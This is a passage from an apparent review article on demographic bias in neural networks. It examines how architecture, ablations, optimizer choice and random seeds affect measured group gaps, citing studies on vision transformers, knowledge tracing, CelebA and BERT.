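The four models didn't have equal overall scores either. With equal numbers of men and women in training, the median Dice score was 0.926 for nnU-Net and 0.858 for U-Net. nnU-Net and DeepLabv3+ scored closer together when trained on equal numbers of Black and White people. Their overall scores were 0.925 and 0.912, but their race gaps were 3.3 and 0.8 points, so a reader who saw only the overall scores could tell little about the difference in the gaps.

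### Transformers and convolutional networks

Mandal, Leavy and Little (2023), in *Biased Attention*, asked whether vision transformers amplify gender bias more than convolutional networks do. They collected pictures of CEOs, engineers, nurses and school teachers through Google and built two training sets of 3,600 pictures each. One had equal numbers of men and women in every occupation. In the other, nine out of ten CEOs and engineers were men and nine out of ten nurses and teachers were women. They fine-tuned four convolutional networks and four transformers, all pretrained on ImageNet, five times on each set, which gave 80 models. Then they tested the models on 1,200 pictures with the sexes balanced and compared the results:

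accuracy difference = |accuracy after balanced training − accuracy after imbalanced training|

When their training data followed a stereotype, the transformers lost an average of 0.17 in accuracy and the convolutional networks lost an average of 0.11. This loss is not the same as a gap between men and women.

The two families' scores overlap, with the convolutional networks ranging from 0.06 for Xception to 0.18 for ResNet152 and the transformers from 0.13 to 0.20. Of the 70 ways to divide the eight scores into two sets of four, four put the second set at least as far ahead as the transformers were, going by the rounded figures. A lead this large would therefore arise about 6% of the time if the family made no difference. Mandal and colleagues suggest that ResNet152 and the transformers both take in a large part of the picture at once and so pick up more cues to gender. If they are right,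 the bias depends on how much of the picture a network can combine, and some convolutional networks can also combine a large part of it.

The researchers also trained the families differently. For the convolutional networks, they trained new final layers for 50 passes and then the last two blocks of convolutions for up to 50 more. For the transformers, they trained new final layers for up to 100 passes and then the whole network at a very low learning rate, which may not have suited these models. Mandal and colleagues also express each accuracy difference as a percentage of the accuracy after balanced training. These figures imply that even with balanced data, the transformers got only about 42% to 48% of the pictures right, compared with about 54% to 74% for the convolutional networks.

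After imbalanced training, the transformers' scores fell to between 26% and 29%. Guessing among the four occupations would give 25%. A network that had learned only to tell men from women would also score 25%, because it would choose between CEO and engineer for every man and between nurse and teacher for every woman. The low scores are consistent with strong reliance on gender, as Mandal and colleagues believe, but they are almost as consistent with poor training.

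Mandal and colleagues' second measure compares how close a network places pictures of an occupation to pictures of men and to pictures of women. On ordinary pictures, the transformers made stronger gender associations than the convolutional networks, whichever training set was used. When the researchers blacked out the faces, the transformers still made the stronger associations after imbalanced training, but after balanced training the convolutional networks did (0.79, versus 0.44 for the transformers). The researchers say they are not sure why.

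They also tested CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with text and can use either type of network to process the pictures. When CLIP chose from 100 occupations for pictures of women, its three most frequent choices made up 59% of its answers with a transformer and 52.5% with a convolutional network. For men, the figures were 48% and 46.5%. These differences are in the same direction as in the main experiment, but they are small, and each figure is an average over only two networks.

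The results of a newer study of facial expressions point in the same direction. Hosseini, Fard and Mahoor (2025), in *Faces of Fairness*, trained seven models on about 405,000 faces from four datasets to recognize seven expressions, such as happiness and fear. They compared age, gender and racial groups on equalized odds, demographic parity, true positive rates and "treatment equality", which compares the ratio of missed cases to false alarms. For each measure they took the expression with the largest gap, then averaged the results into a bias score from 0 to 100. The last column below averages the three measures other than treatment equality.

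| Model | Average accuracy over expressions | Bias score | Score without treatment equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT (transformer) | 59.2% | 19.0 | 12.0 |
| CLIP (transformer) | 47.5% | 16.7 | 12.8 |
| MobileNet (convolutional) | 57.3% | 15.6 | 11.1 |
| POSTER (built for expressions) | 62.4% | 15.5 | 11.4 |
| CEPrompt (built for expressions) | 61.7% | 15.4 | 11.5 |
| XceptionNet (convolutional) | 57.1% | 15.3 | 10.7 |
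| ResNet (convolutional) | 54.7% | 14.6 | 10.7 |

The two general-purpose transformers, ViT and CLIP, have the highest scores in both of the last columns, but most of ViT's lead comes from treatment equality. Without it, ViT is about one point above MobileNet, and CLIP has the highest score. ViT had the smallest age gaps of the seven models on equalized odds and demographic parity. POSTER and CEPrompt, which also use transformer components, scored about the same as the convolutional networks but were more accurate.

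Including demographic parity makes the scores misleading. Across the four datasets, about 53% of the women's faces and 35% of the men's are labeled "happy", so a perfect model would label women happy roughly 18 points more often than men if the test faces had the same mix. All seven models had smaller differences, between 13.7 and 16.1 points. ViT's difference was the largest and therefore the closest to the difference in the labels, but this makes its score worse.

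Hosseini and colleagues trained the models differently. Four trained for 30 passes through the data, while CLIP, POSTER and CEPrompt got 5 passes of fine-tuning. The learning rate was 0.001 for five models and 0.00001 for ViT and POSTER. The paper reports no repeated runs, though a one-point gap between models could easily come from the random seed. The researchers used another program, DeepFace, to estimate each person's age, gender and race, and they warn that its mistakes may correlate with those attributes.

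The newer study supports the older one on transformers but has the same weakness, since ViT differed from the convolutional networks in learning rate as well as design. Because they share this flaw, the two studies together are not much stronger evidence than one.

### Model size and the choice of optimizer

How much such differences in training can matter is clearer from Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*. Earlier benchmarks such as MEDFAIR had covered only medical images. Tan, Hu and Zhang used four datasets of people, two of skin conditions and one of birds, Waterbirds, where the "groups" are land and water backgrounds. They compared four sizes of ResNet, from 18 to 101 layers, and separately compared four optimizers and six batch sizes on ResNet-18. For each choice they calculated how far the average results spread,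 as a standard deviation. These are the spreads for the gap between groups, in percentage points of accuracy or, for the two skin datasets, AUC:

| Dataset | Groups | Optimizer | Batch size | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | men, women | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| UTKFace | white, non-white | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| FairFace | men, women | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Facet | men, women | 1.11 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
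| HAM10000 | younger, older | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Fitzpatrick17k | lighter, darker skin | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| Waterbirds | land, water | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.37 |

The choice of optimizer affected the gap more than model size did on all seven datasets. Across the benchmark's five measures, which include overall performance and the worse-off group's score, varying the optimizer produced the largest spread in 23 of 35 comparisons.

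Larger ResNets were not reliably fairer. On Facet, where the task is to say whether a person's face is visible, the gap between men and women was 4.3 points with ResNet-18, 5.6 with ResNet-34, 5.0 with ResNet-50 and 4.9 with ResNet-101. Size helped mainly on Waterbirds, where going from 18 to 101 layers raised accuracy from 85.6% to 90.1% and brought the groups much closer on equalized odds. Size also affected every measure there except the accuracy gap more than the choice of optimizer did. Tan and colleagues advise against relying on Waterbirds to judge fairness, since many remedies that work on it fail on data about people.

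Some of these spreads are probably noise. The gap varied by about one point between repeated runs of the same ResNet on Facet. If each average covers five runs, as in the benchmark's main results, run-to-run variation alone would produce a spread of about 0.4 points between four averages. That is close to the 0.47 for model size and well below the 1.11 for the optimizer. On HAM10000, a set of skin lesion images, the runs varied so much that neither spread exceeds what chance would produce.

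On Facet, models can also have nearly the same accuracy but different gaps, even when they share an architecture. ResNet-18 was right 67.6% of the time when trained with SGD, a common optimizer, and 67.5% with AdamW, another common one. The gap between men and women was 4.3 points with SGD and 6.8 with AdamW.

SGD gave the smallest gap on CelebA, but AdamW did on Fitzpatrick17k. Tan and colleagues found that many methods designed to reduce bias did no better than ordinary training with well-chosen settings. The exception was RandAugment, which randomly distorts the training images and often both improved accuracy and narrowed the gaps.

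These results weaken the older comparisons, which let optimizers, learning rates or training schedules differ between architectures. They don't refute those comparisons, because Tan and colleagues varied only depth within one family of convolutional networks in this test, and a transformer may differ from a ResNet by more than a ResNet-101 differs from a ResNet-18.

Another part of the benchmark does compare very different models. The researchers asked large vision-language models questions about the pictures without training them further. When asked whether people in CelebA had wavy hair, Llama 3.2 (90 billion parameters) was right 76.2% of the time and Gemma 3 (27 billion) 74.0%, with gaps between men and women of 17.9 and 4.5 points. When asked to classify the race of people in FairFace, they were right 61.3% and 59.4% of the time, but Llama had the smaller gap, 0.6 points against 5.7.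 Tan and colleagues conclude that switching to another family of models changes the gaps more than scaling up does. Their figures for Gemma don't fit this well, since its average gap over five datasets fell from 10.5 points at 4 billion parameters to 2.1 at 12 billion, then rose to 3.2 at 27 billion. Llama and Gemma also come from different companies and learned from different data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of architecture.

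## Can a difference in bias be traced to one part of an architecture?

Llama and Gemma differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which difference matters. Researchers can test a single component with an ablation, in which they remove it, train the model again with everything else unchanged, and see how the results change. In a study of networks that predict students' answers, Dang and colleagues found that removing one component eliminated the extra bias of the most accurate network.

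Researchers call this task knowledge tracing. The model uses a student's past answers, each marked right or wrong, to estimate the probability that the student will answer a question correctly. Teaching software uses these estimates to decide which skills a student should practice and when to stop. If the estimates are less accurate for one group, students in that group may spend more time on the wrong exercises.

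### Four architectures and what they know about a question

The four networks differ in how they use a student's history. DKT is a recurrent network that processes the answers in order and updates a running summary after each one. DKVMN keeps a table with a fixed part that represents concepts and a changing part that holds the student's level on each. SAKT uses attention to weight all the past answers by their relevance to the next question. *Context-Aware Attentive Knowledge Tracing* (Ghosh, Heffernan and Lan, 2020) introduced AKT, which also uses attention but gives older answers less weight and represents each question and answer in the context of the earlier ones.

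AKT also has more information about the questions. Many questions have too few answers for a network to learn much about each one, so most knowledge-tracing models treat all questions on the same skill as interchangeable. AKT represents a question q as

x = s + μ_q · d

Here s is a list of numbers that represents the skill, d is a list that describes how questions on that skill vary, and μ_q is a single number for this question's difficulty. Two questions on adding fractions share s and d but can differ in μ_q. Ghosh and colleagues took the idea from the Rasch model, a classic model of test results in which the chance of a right answer depends only on the question's difficulty and the person's ability.

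### The data and the tests

Dang and colleagues trained all four networks on two datasets. The larger one, from the online mathematics platform Eedi, has 15.9 million answers from 118,971 students. The students are roughly 7 to 18 years old and answer multiple-choice questions with four options, according to *Results and Insights from Diagnostic Questions* (2021). *Instructions and Guide for Diagnostic Questions* (2020) explains that one field records whether financial disadvantage makes a student eligible for free school meals or the pupil premium. The pupil premium is extra funding that English schools receive for disadvantaged pupils. The eligibility field is empty for 71% of the students.

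The smaller dataset, OULAD, has 166,875 assessment submissions from 19,822 students at the Open University in Britain. Dang and colleagues counted a submission as correct if it scored at least 70.

All four networks used the same split of students in each dataset, with 70% for training, 10% for deciding when to stop training and 20% for testing. The researchers measured group gaps mainly with ABROCA, the area between two groups' ROC curves. Because chance alone makes ABROCA positive, they shuffled the group labels among the students 200 times and counted how often the shuffled groups differed at least as much as the real ones. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/201, or about 0.005. They also resampled the test students with replacement to get a 95% interval for each gap. Both procedures keep each student's answers together, because answers from the same student tend to be similar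 and so aren't independent evidence.

### The most accurate network on Eedi

The last row of the table shows AKT without the difficulty numbers.

| Network | AUC | ABROCA, poorer students vs. others | ABROCA, girls vs. boys |
|---|---|---|---|
| DKT | 0.765 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| DKVMN | 0.757 | 0.018 | 0.003 |
| SAKT | 0.757 | 0.018 | 0.003 |
| AKT | 0.807 | 0.023 | 0.004 |
| AKT without question difficulty | 0.766 | 0.018 | 0.003 |

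All four full networks ranked poorer students' answers less accurately than other students' answers, and the gap was significant for each network. AKT had the highest AUC and the largest gap. Dang and colleagues compared AKT and DKT on the same resampled sets of students and found that AKT's ABROCA was 0.005 higher, with a 95% interval from 0.0025 to 0.0068. When they trained both networks with three random seeds, AKT's ABROCA stayed between 0.0231 and 0.0234 and DKT's between 0.0180 and 0.0186, so the seed doesn't explain the difference.

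Poorer students probably get better predictions from AKT than from DKT. AKT's overall AUC is 4.2 points higher, while the AUC gap between the groups is only half a point wider (2.3 points against 1.8), so poorer students seem to have gained slightly less than the others. Dang and colleagues' statement that disadvantaged subgroups "pay part of the bill" for AKT's accuracy is therefore misleading. AKT is the most biased of the four networks on only some measures. On equalized odds, with a threshold of 0.5, it had the smallest gap, 0.089 against 0.090 to 0.092 for the others, though these differences are tiny.

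### What the ablation proves

Removing question difficulty lowered AKT's AUC by about four points and its ABROCA by 0.005, to the level of the other networks. Dang and colleagues report no repeat runs of the reduced network, but the drop in ABROCA is about eight times the largest spread between seeds in the full networks. This is good evidence that the question-difficulty component causes the extra gap in AKT on these data.

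This ablation is much weaker evidence about architecture, because removing the component also removes the information about individual questions that only AKT receives. The reduced AKT still has its own form of attention, yet its AUC and ABROCA are almost the same as DKT's. A recurrent network, a memory table and two kinds of attention all had a gap of 0.018 when they received the same information. On this evidence, the way the network processes a student's history hardly affects the gap.

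To separate the information from the architecture, one would give question difficulty to the other networks too. Ghosh and colleagues did that in 2020, but they measured only accuracy. These are their AUCs on ASSISTments2017, a dataset from an online tutoring platform:

| Network | Without question difficulty | With question difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| DKT | 0.726 | 0.754 |
| DKVMN | 0.707 | 0.763 |
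| SAKT | 0.657 | 0.714 |
| AKT | 0.728 | 0.770 |

All four networks gained, and DKVMN and SAKT gained more than AKT. On another dataset from the same platform, DKT hardly gained (0.817 to 0.818), so the architecture seems to affect how much a network uses the information.

In *simpleKT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested a simpler attention network that includes question difficulty but not AKT's special treatment of older answers. On a smaller set of Eedi answers, covering 948 questions, it reached an AUC of 0.8035, compared with 0.8033 for AKT. Without question difficulty, its AUC fell to 0.7646. These figures are close to Dang and colleagues' 0.807 and 0.766, which suggests that AKT's advantage on Eedi comes mainly from information about individual questions, with little contribution from the rest of its design.

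If the group gap depends in the same way on the information a model uses, DKT with question difficulty would also have an ABROCA of about 0.023. A school that switched from AKT to standard DKT would then narrow the gap only because DKT doesn't use question difficulty.

It is unclear why question difficulty would widen the gap. Dang and colleagues suggest that the difficulty numbers may reflect differences in which questions each group receives, but they didn't test this. It is also possible that better-off students answer a wider mix of easy and hard questions. Knowing the difficulty would then raise the AUC more for them, even if the estimates for any given question were equally good for both groups. The results by age would fit such an explanation. The full AKT's AUC was 1.7 points higher for students under 13 than for those aged 16 and over, while the reduced AKT's was 0.4 points lower.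 Comparing groups on the same questions would help to test these explanations.

### A dataset where the architectures hardly differ

OULAD allows a rough check because each of its 188 assessments has its own skill. Knowing the question adds nothing to knowing the skill, so AKT has no extra information, and it had no advantage in accuracy. The four models' AUCs ranged from 0.839 to 0.841, and their ABROCA between men and women ranged from 0.015 to 0.019. Changing the seed moved that ABROCA by up to 0.0034, almost as much as changing the architecture.

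OULAD also provides much less evidence than Eedi. Each test student contributes seven or eight predictions, and *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025) reports that ABROCA tests often miss real bias in samples of modest size. The gaps by disability, prior education and the deprivation of a student's area were not significant on OULAD, but that doesn't show they are absent.

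The choice of pass mark mattered more than the choice of network. The university's official pass mark is 40, but about 96% of submissions reach it, which leaves few failures to predict. That is why Dang and colleagues used 70. They then repeated the analysis with marks of 40 and 60:

| Score that counts as correct | ABROCA between men and women, four networks | p-values |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.032 to 0.039 | 0.045 or lower |
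| 60 | 0.007 to 0.014 | above 0.05 |
| 70 | 0.015 to 0.019 | 0.025 or lower |

Moving the mark from 60 to 40 raised every network's ABROCA by at least 0.018, while the networks differed by at most 0.007 at any one mark. The gap between deprived areas and the middle group was about 0.004 and far from significant at a mark of 70, but between 0.032 and 0.039 and significant at 40.

The larger ABROCA values at a pass mark of 40 don't necessarily mean more bias. Only about 1,100 of the 29,183 test submissions count as failures at that mark, and Borchers and Baker found that such imbalance makes ABROCA more skewed and less certain. The p-values account for this, but some are only just below 0.05. Even SAKT's p-value of 0.025 at a mark of 70 was too high to remain significant after correction for the 44 tests in the main analysis, though the other three networks' results did remain significant.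 An auditor who had tried only one mark could have reported bias by gender alone, bias by gender and deprivation, or no significant bias by gender, depending on the mark.

### Two remedies that left the gap in place

Dang and colleagues tried to close the gaps with two standard methods. Reweighting makes some training examples count more than others:

weight ∝ P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome)

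With proportions like those among the Eedi test students, a right answer from a poorer student would get a weight of about 1.11 and a wrong one about 0.88. After weighting, both groups have the same share of right answers. Adversarial training adds a small second network that is trained to predict a student's group from the main network's internal features, and adjusts the main network so that this prediction fails.

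Neither method helped on Eedi, where AKT's ABROCA stayed at 0.023 and the other networks' at 0.018 or 0.019. On OULAD, adversarial training at full strength cut AKT's gender ABROCA from 0.019 to 0.004, but it also lowered AUC from 0.839 to 0.711, and the ABROCA reduction was not statistically significant (p = 0.20). In every other case, ABROCA changed by at most 0.0015.

With the adversarial method at full strength, the second network did no better than chance at recognizing groups, so the method apparently worked as designed. At a tenth of that strength, the second network learned to recognize groups from DKT's and SAKT's features, which rules out a simple programming error. It never learned to do so from AKT's features, so the check is weaker for AKT.

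It is perhaps not surprising that reweighting failed, because reweighting mainly corrects the association between group and outcome, while ABROCA depends only on how a network ranks the answers within each group. Raising all the poorer students' scores by the same amount, for example, would leave ABROCA unchanged. Similarly, hiding a student's group doesn't make that student's answers easier to predict.

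The gaps also varied across skills. For the 195 Eedi skills with enough data, AKT's median ABROCA between poorer students and the rest was 0.029, compared with 0.018 expected by chance in samples of that size. The worst skill reached 0.122, more than five times the gap for all skills combined. Dang and colleagues count 39 skills with a significant gap but treat this as an upper limit, because for this test they shuffled individual answers instead of whole students.

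### What an ablation has to hold fixed

Machine learning researchers often change several things at once when only one of them produces the improvement. Ablations became a common demand because of this habit, which *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) criticizes. To support a causal claim about architecture, an ablation has to leave the model's information, size and training settings unchanged. Dang and colleagues' ablation changed the information, and it also made the model smaller by removing a difficulty number for each of 27,613 questions. A control could keep the component but shuffle the question labels at random within each skill, so that the network had as many weights as before but no useful information about difficulty. If its ABROCA still fell to 0.018, the information would be the cause.

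A single run on a single dataset is also not enough to trace a difference in bias to one part of an architecture. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) warns against ablations with one seed and one setting, and adds that a component's contribution on one benchmark may not carry over to another. For example, the difficulty numbers contribute nothing on OULAD.

Few researchers have removed or changed one component, retrained the network and measured a group gap. The cleanest experiments change only the network's size and keep the inputs the same. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) reports that making networks deeper or wider did not hurt performance on the worst-served group. Larger pretrained networks did better for that group on Waterbirds and on a language task, but not on CelebA. Networks trained from scratch did not improve with size.

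Graph networks, which make predictions about people partly from their connections, have the same problem as AKT. *Chasing Fairness in Graphs* (Jiang, Han and colleagues, 2023) states that these networks are less fair than plain multilayer perceptrons because they combine each person's data with that of their neighbors. *BeMap* (Lin, Kang and colleagues, 2023) compared two networks that differed only in this step, with the same layer sizes and the same function between layers. A simple classifier could guess a sensitive attribute more accurately from the features of the network that used neighbors. But neighbors usually shared that attribute, so the step brought in new information about it. The experiment also measured only how much the features revealed about the attribute, not a gap in performance between groups.

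Other researchers switch off parts of a trained network without retraining it, but such tests are easy to get wrong. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, studied GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, the units that carry out attention in parallel within a layer. One natural way of switching off a head acts after the network has mixed the heads' outputs, so it removes a bit of each head's output. The effects measured this way were almost uncorrelated with those from the correct method (r = 0.057), and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

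Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, used a sounder method on a model that predicts people's occupations from photographs. They switched off 4 of its 384 attention heads by replacing each head's output with its average over all the pictures. The association between gender and predicted occupation, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.381 to 0.362, and accuracy rose slightly, from 64.3% to 64.7%. Switching off random heads in the same layers left the association at 0.381 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.002. The researchers used the same pictures to choose their rule for selecting heads, which favors their four heads over the random ones, but that probably doesn't explain a difference of more than nine standard deviations.

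The model recognized 29.6% of female doctors as doctors, up from 13.4%, but its accuracy on nurses fell by 5.4 points. The same approach barely changed the association with age. *GKnow* (2026) reports a similar side effect in language models, where switching off neurons linked to gender stereotypes also damaged factual knowledge about gender.

These experiments locate a bias in a network's learned weights. The heads in CLIP's image network share one design and differ only in what they learned. A network trained from the start without those four heads might well learn the same associations in other heads.

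## How much does the random seed change a group gap?

On the Eedi data, new seeds hardly changed the ABROCA of the two student models that Dang and colleagues retrained. In an experiment on face photographs, retraining one network with the same seed changed the gap between men and women by more than 12 percentage points. A small difference between architectures can therefore be convincing on the Eedi data, while a much larger one on the faces could be due to chance.

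### Where the variation comes from

*Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) separates randomness in the training method, which a seed controls, from randomness in the hardware and software, which it doesn't. Randomness in the training method comes from the starting weights, the data order and often dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each step. Randomness in the software can arise when a library picks a different routine for the same calculation from one run to the next.

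A graphics processor may also add the same numbers in a different order, which can change the result. In the usual number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) describes training the same small graph network 1,000 times, with ten passes through the data each time. No two of the trained networks had the same weights. Deterministic training took 0.48 seconds instead of 0.18.

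Rounding can matter almost as much as the seed. In *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, the accuracy of an image classifier had a standard deviation of 0.027 when the seed changed between runs and 0.020 when it didn't. Summers and Dinneen found that each source of randomness they tested made the finished models differ by about the same amount. Training seems to amplify any small difference until it reaches a similar size, so several sources together have little more effect than one. Dividing 0.020 by 0.027 therefore doesn't give the share of the variation that rounding causes.

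These results are about accuracy and individual predictions. A group gap could vary less than these across seeds if the changes in predictions cancel out within each group, or more if the changes occur mostly in one group.

### Sixteen runs with one seed

In *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?*, Qian, Pham and colleagues (2021) measured how hardware and software affect group gaps. They reproduced 27 ways of training image classifiers from four earlier papers, 5 of them ordinary baselines and 22 meant to reduce bias. They trained each one 16 times with the same data, starting weights and order of examples, then scored the 432 models on seven measures of bias.

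Demographic parity varied most across seeds for a ResNet-18 trained on CelebA with a penalty meant to reduce bias. Its demographic parity difference was 27.3% in the fairest run and 39.9% in the least fair. In earlier work, the team found that accuracy varied by at most 2.9 points across seeds.

The 12.6-point range is an extreme case, picked from 189 combinations of method and measure. The range of 16 values is also naturally wide, about 3.5 standard deviations if they follow a bell curve, and the standard deviation here was 2.9 points. The penalty itself probably caused much of the instability. The gap in true positive rates varied by 2.1 points for the ordinary network on the same task and by 7.2 points with the penalty. In 36 of the 103 comparisons where a method reduced bias, it also made the bias vary more between runs.

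At the other extreme, the demographic parity of an ordinary ResNet-50 that labeled objects in photographs varied by less than 0.1 points between runs, averaged over many kinds of object. For one kind, however, a related measure called normalized disparate impact differed by 100 points between runs, the full range from completely fair (0%) to completely unfair (100%). Qian and colleagues note that a 20% threshold on this measure has figured in a US legal case. One of the systems they reproduced scored 17.9% in one run and 20.4% in another, so chance determined whether it met the threshold.

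Chance can also reverse a comparison between two methods. Qian and colleagues tested gradient reversal, which trains a network to hide group membership, on small photographs whose "groups" were color and grayscale. They measured how much each model exaggerated the associations in its training data. Over 16 runs, the technique averaged 8.7% and the baseline 7.4% (p = 0.0011), so it made the bias worse. But one run of the technique scored 6.1% and one run of the baseline scored 7.8%, so comparing only those two would have suggested an improvement. A lucky pair of runs could have misled a researcher in this way in 14 of the 154 comparisons between a method and its baseline.

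Qian and colleagues found 32 papers on fairness in deep learning at leading conferences from 2016 to 2020, and only 11 (34.4%) used several runs. PyTorch and TensorFlow already offered a deterministic mode, but at the time it did not remove all variation between runs.

### Data order and the smallest group

Ganesh and colleagues separated the effect of the starting weights from that of the data order. Their main task was to use ten facts about a Californian to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 64 units for 300 passes through the training data. They measured the gap between women and men as the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates.

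The network was trained 50 times with both the starting weights and the order of the training data varying, 50 times with only the starting weights varying, and 50 times with only the data order varying. The final group gaps were spread about as widely when only the data order varied as when both did. The spread was much smaller when only the starting weights varied.

They also recorded the gap after every pass from 100 to 300 and correlated these records between pairs of runs. A correlation near 1 means the gap rose and fell at the same points in both runs.

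| Task and network | Same order, different starting weights | Same starting weights, different order |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| Employment | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Smiling faces (CelebA) | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| Income, larger network (2,048 and 64 units) | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Income, 30% dropout | 0.80 | 0.13 |

The most recent training batches largely determine the gap. Ganesh and colleagues took 1,000 saved networks from different runs and stages of training and trained them all further on the same batches. The networks' gaps became more similar as they shared more batches, and a single pass of 1,070 batches removed most of the differences. When the batches came from the end of a pass that had left another network with a small gap, the 1,000 networks also ended up with small gaps.

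Women earning more than $50,000 were the smallest of the four combinations of sex and income in the data, and their predictions were the least stable. The share of them whose prediction changed at least once after pass 100 was almost twice that of any other combination. Ganesh and colleagues' explanation is that a network with few examples of a group makes less certain predictions for its members, so a few new batches can push many of them across the threshold. Two standard estimates of uncertainty were highest for this group, which supports the explanation but doesn't prove that size is the cause. High-earning women might also be harder to recognize from the ten facts. Resampling the training data to vary only the size of the group would help settle this.

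Because the gap keeps changing within a run, one long run can be used to estimate how much it varies across seeds. The gaps after passes 100 to 300 of a single run had almost the same distribution as the final gaps of 200 separate runs, with the cumulative distributions at most 0.07 apart (p = 0.71 for a difference). Ganesh and colleagues estimate that checking 50 passes of one run instead of training 50 networks cuts computation by a factor of 50. Longer training didn't stabilize the gap, which was still fluctuating in a run of 3,000 passes.

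They then changed the gap deliberately by reordering the data for one more training pass. They put equal numbers of high-earning and low-earning women in the last batches and moved the leftover examples to the beginning. This reduced the gap about as well as established bias-reduction methods. A ratio of one high earner to three low earners made the gap larger than in ordinary training. Neither ordering had much effect on overall performance. Someone could therefore make a model less fair without changing any training examples, and checking its accuracy would not reveal this.

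### Does data order dominate in large networks?

These networks were all very small. Even for the CelebA task, only a small network was trained, on features from a pretrained ResNet-50 whose weights were fixed. Qian and colleagues' results suggest that factors other than data order matter more in deeper networks. Their 16 runs used the same data order and starting weights, so the gaps should have been nearly equal if data order determined them, but in some cases they were far apart.

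Summers and Dinneen's results are also hard to reconcile with the idea that starting weights hardly matter. However, they measured how much the finished models differed, and two models can disagree about many individuals and still have the same group gap. Perhaps a network with one hidden layer learns much the same function from any starting weights, while a deep network amplifies differences in them, but none of these studies tested that.

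The learning rate may matter too. Ganesh and colleagues report a single rate for all 300 passes, so the last batches could change the network as much as earlier ones. Developers of large language models usually lower the rate toward the end, which should make the last batches matter less. They also often train for only about one pass through the text, so they may have no long series of later passes to use in place of repeated runs.

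### Pretraining seeds in language models

Pretraining a language model repeatedly is expensive, and few groups have done it often enough to measure the variation. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained 25 copies of BERT with different starting weights and text order. On top of each copy, they trained five small networks to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and tested them on 720 sentences about 60 occupations. As in D'Amour and colleagues' study, the bias score was the correlation between a model's use of gender and the actual share of women in each occupation.

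Accuracy averaged 62.6%, give or take 1.2 points, while the bias score ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. Some of that range comes from the small networks, so Sellam and colleagues averaged the five scores for each copy of BERT. These averages had a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.11. When they instead drew groups of five scores at random, regardless of copy, the standard deviation of the group averages was only 0.05.

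Averaging five independent scores divides their standard deviation by √5, or about 2.2. A standard deviation of 0.05 for the averages of random groups therefore implies about 0.11 for single scores, which is also the value for the averages within each copy. Averaging over five small networks on one copy hardly reduced the spread, so most of the variation must come from pretraining.

The researchers also trained 25 small networks on each of five copies. Two of the copies scored 0.368 and 0.571, a difference of 0.203 (p = 0.009). This p-value is somewhat too low, because the higher-scoring copy already stood out and five copies allow ten possible pairs. But the difference is larger than the 0.162 drop in average score from a remedy the team tested, extra pretraining on text with the gendered pronouns swapped at random. Comparing an untreated copy with a treated copy from another seed could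 hide the benefit entirely or make it look twice as large. Sellam and colleagues therefore supply a statistical method, the Multi-Bootstrap, that accounts for both seeds and test examples.

Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, did the same for models that generate text. They added nine seeds to each of five sizes of the Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, for a total of 50 runs. Training was mostly stable and models of the same size had similar accuracy, except for two of the ten runs at the largest size, which had sudden spikes in their training error and ended with unusual accuracy. Despite the similar accuracy, agreement between seeds on individual multiple-choice questions was only about halfway between chance and perfect.

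Scores on the gender-bias tests varied widely. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that this reflects unreliable tests, with too few or badly written items, rather than real differences in bias. They did not check this, but one could score the same models on new items and see whether the same seeds again scored as the most biased. The suspicion is less convincing for the two copies of BERT, because the Multi-Bootstrap accounts for the limited number of occupations in the test.

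### Seeds in fine-tuning

Most developers only fine-tune a pretrained model, so the random seed might matter less. Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Your fairness may vary*, fine-tuned more than a dozen language models to recognize toxic comments. They compared comments that mention religion, race or gender with comments that don't, so their groups are topics, not people. The equalized odds difference could vary more between seeds than accuracy did, and model size explained little of the variation in fairness.

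Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. The effect of the seed on accuracy varied widely between tasks, though they did not measure group gaps. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.07 points for recognizing duplicate questions and 18.2 points for one version of a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy on that second task averaged 69.6%. Three successful runs near 85% and two failed ones near 47% would give almost exactly that average and spread, so the large standard deviation may mostly reflect failed training, and a group gap calculated from a failed run would mean very little.

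Tasks whose overall accuracy varies less between seeds are more relevant to fairness. On a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy averaged 85.1% with a standard deviation of 0.24 points, yet two models with different seeds gave different answers to about 5% of the questions. If most of the changed answers came from one small group, the gap between that group and the others could change by many points.

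In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied another kind of bias, reasoning errors such as making a different choice when the same facts are reworded. They fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B with three seeds each and measured 32 such biases. Bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than scores on a knowledge test did. Some biases were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another, though three seeds are too few to measure the spread well. The choice of pretrained model influenced the overall pattern of biases more than the fine-tuning data did.

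### Speech recognition

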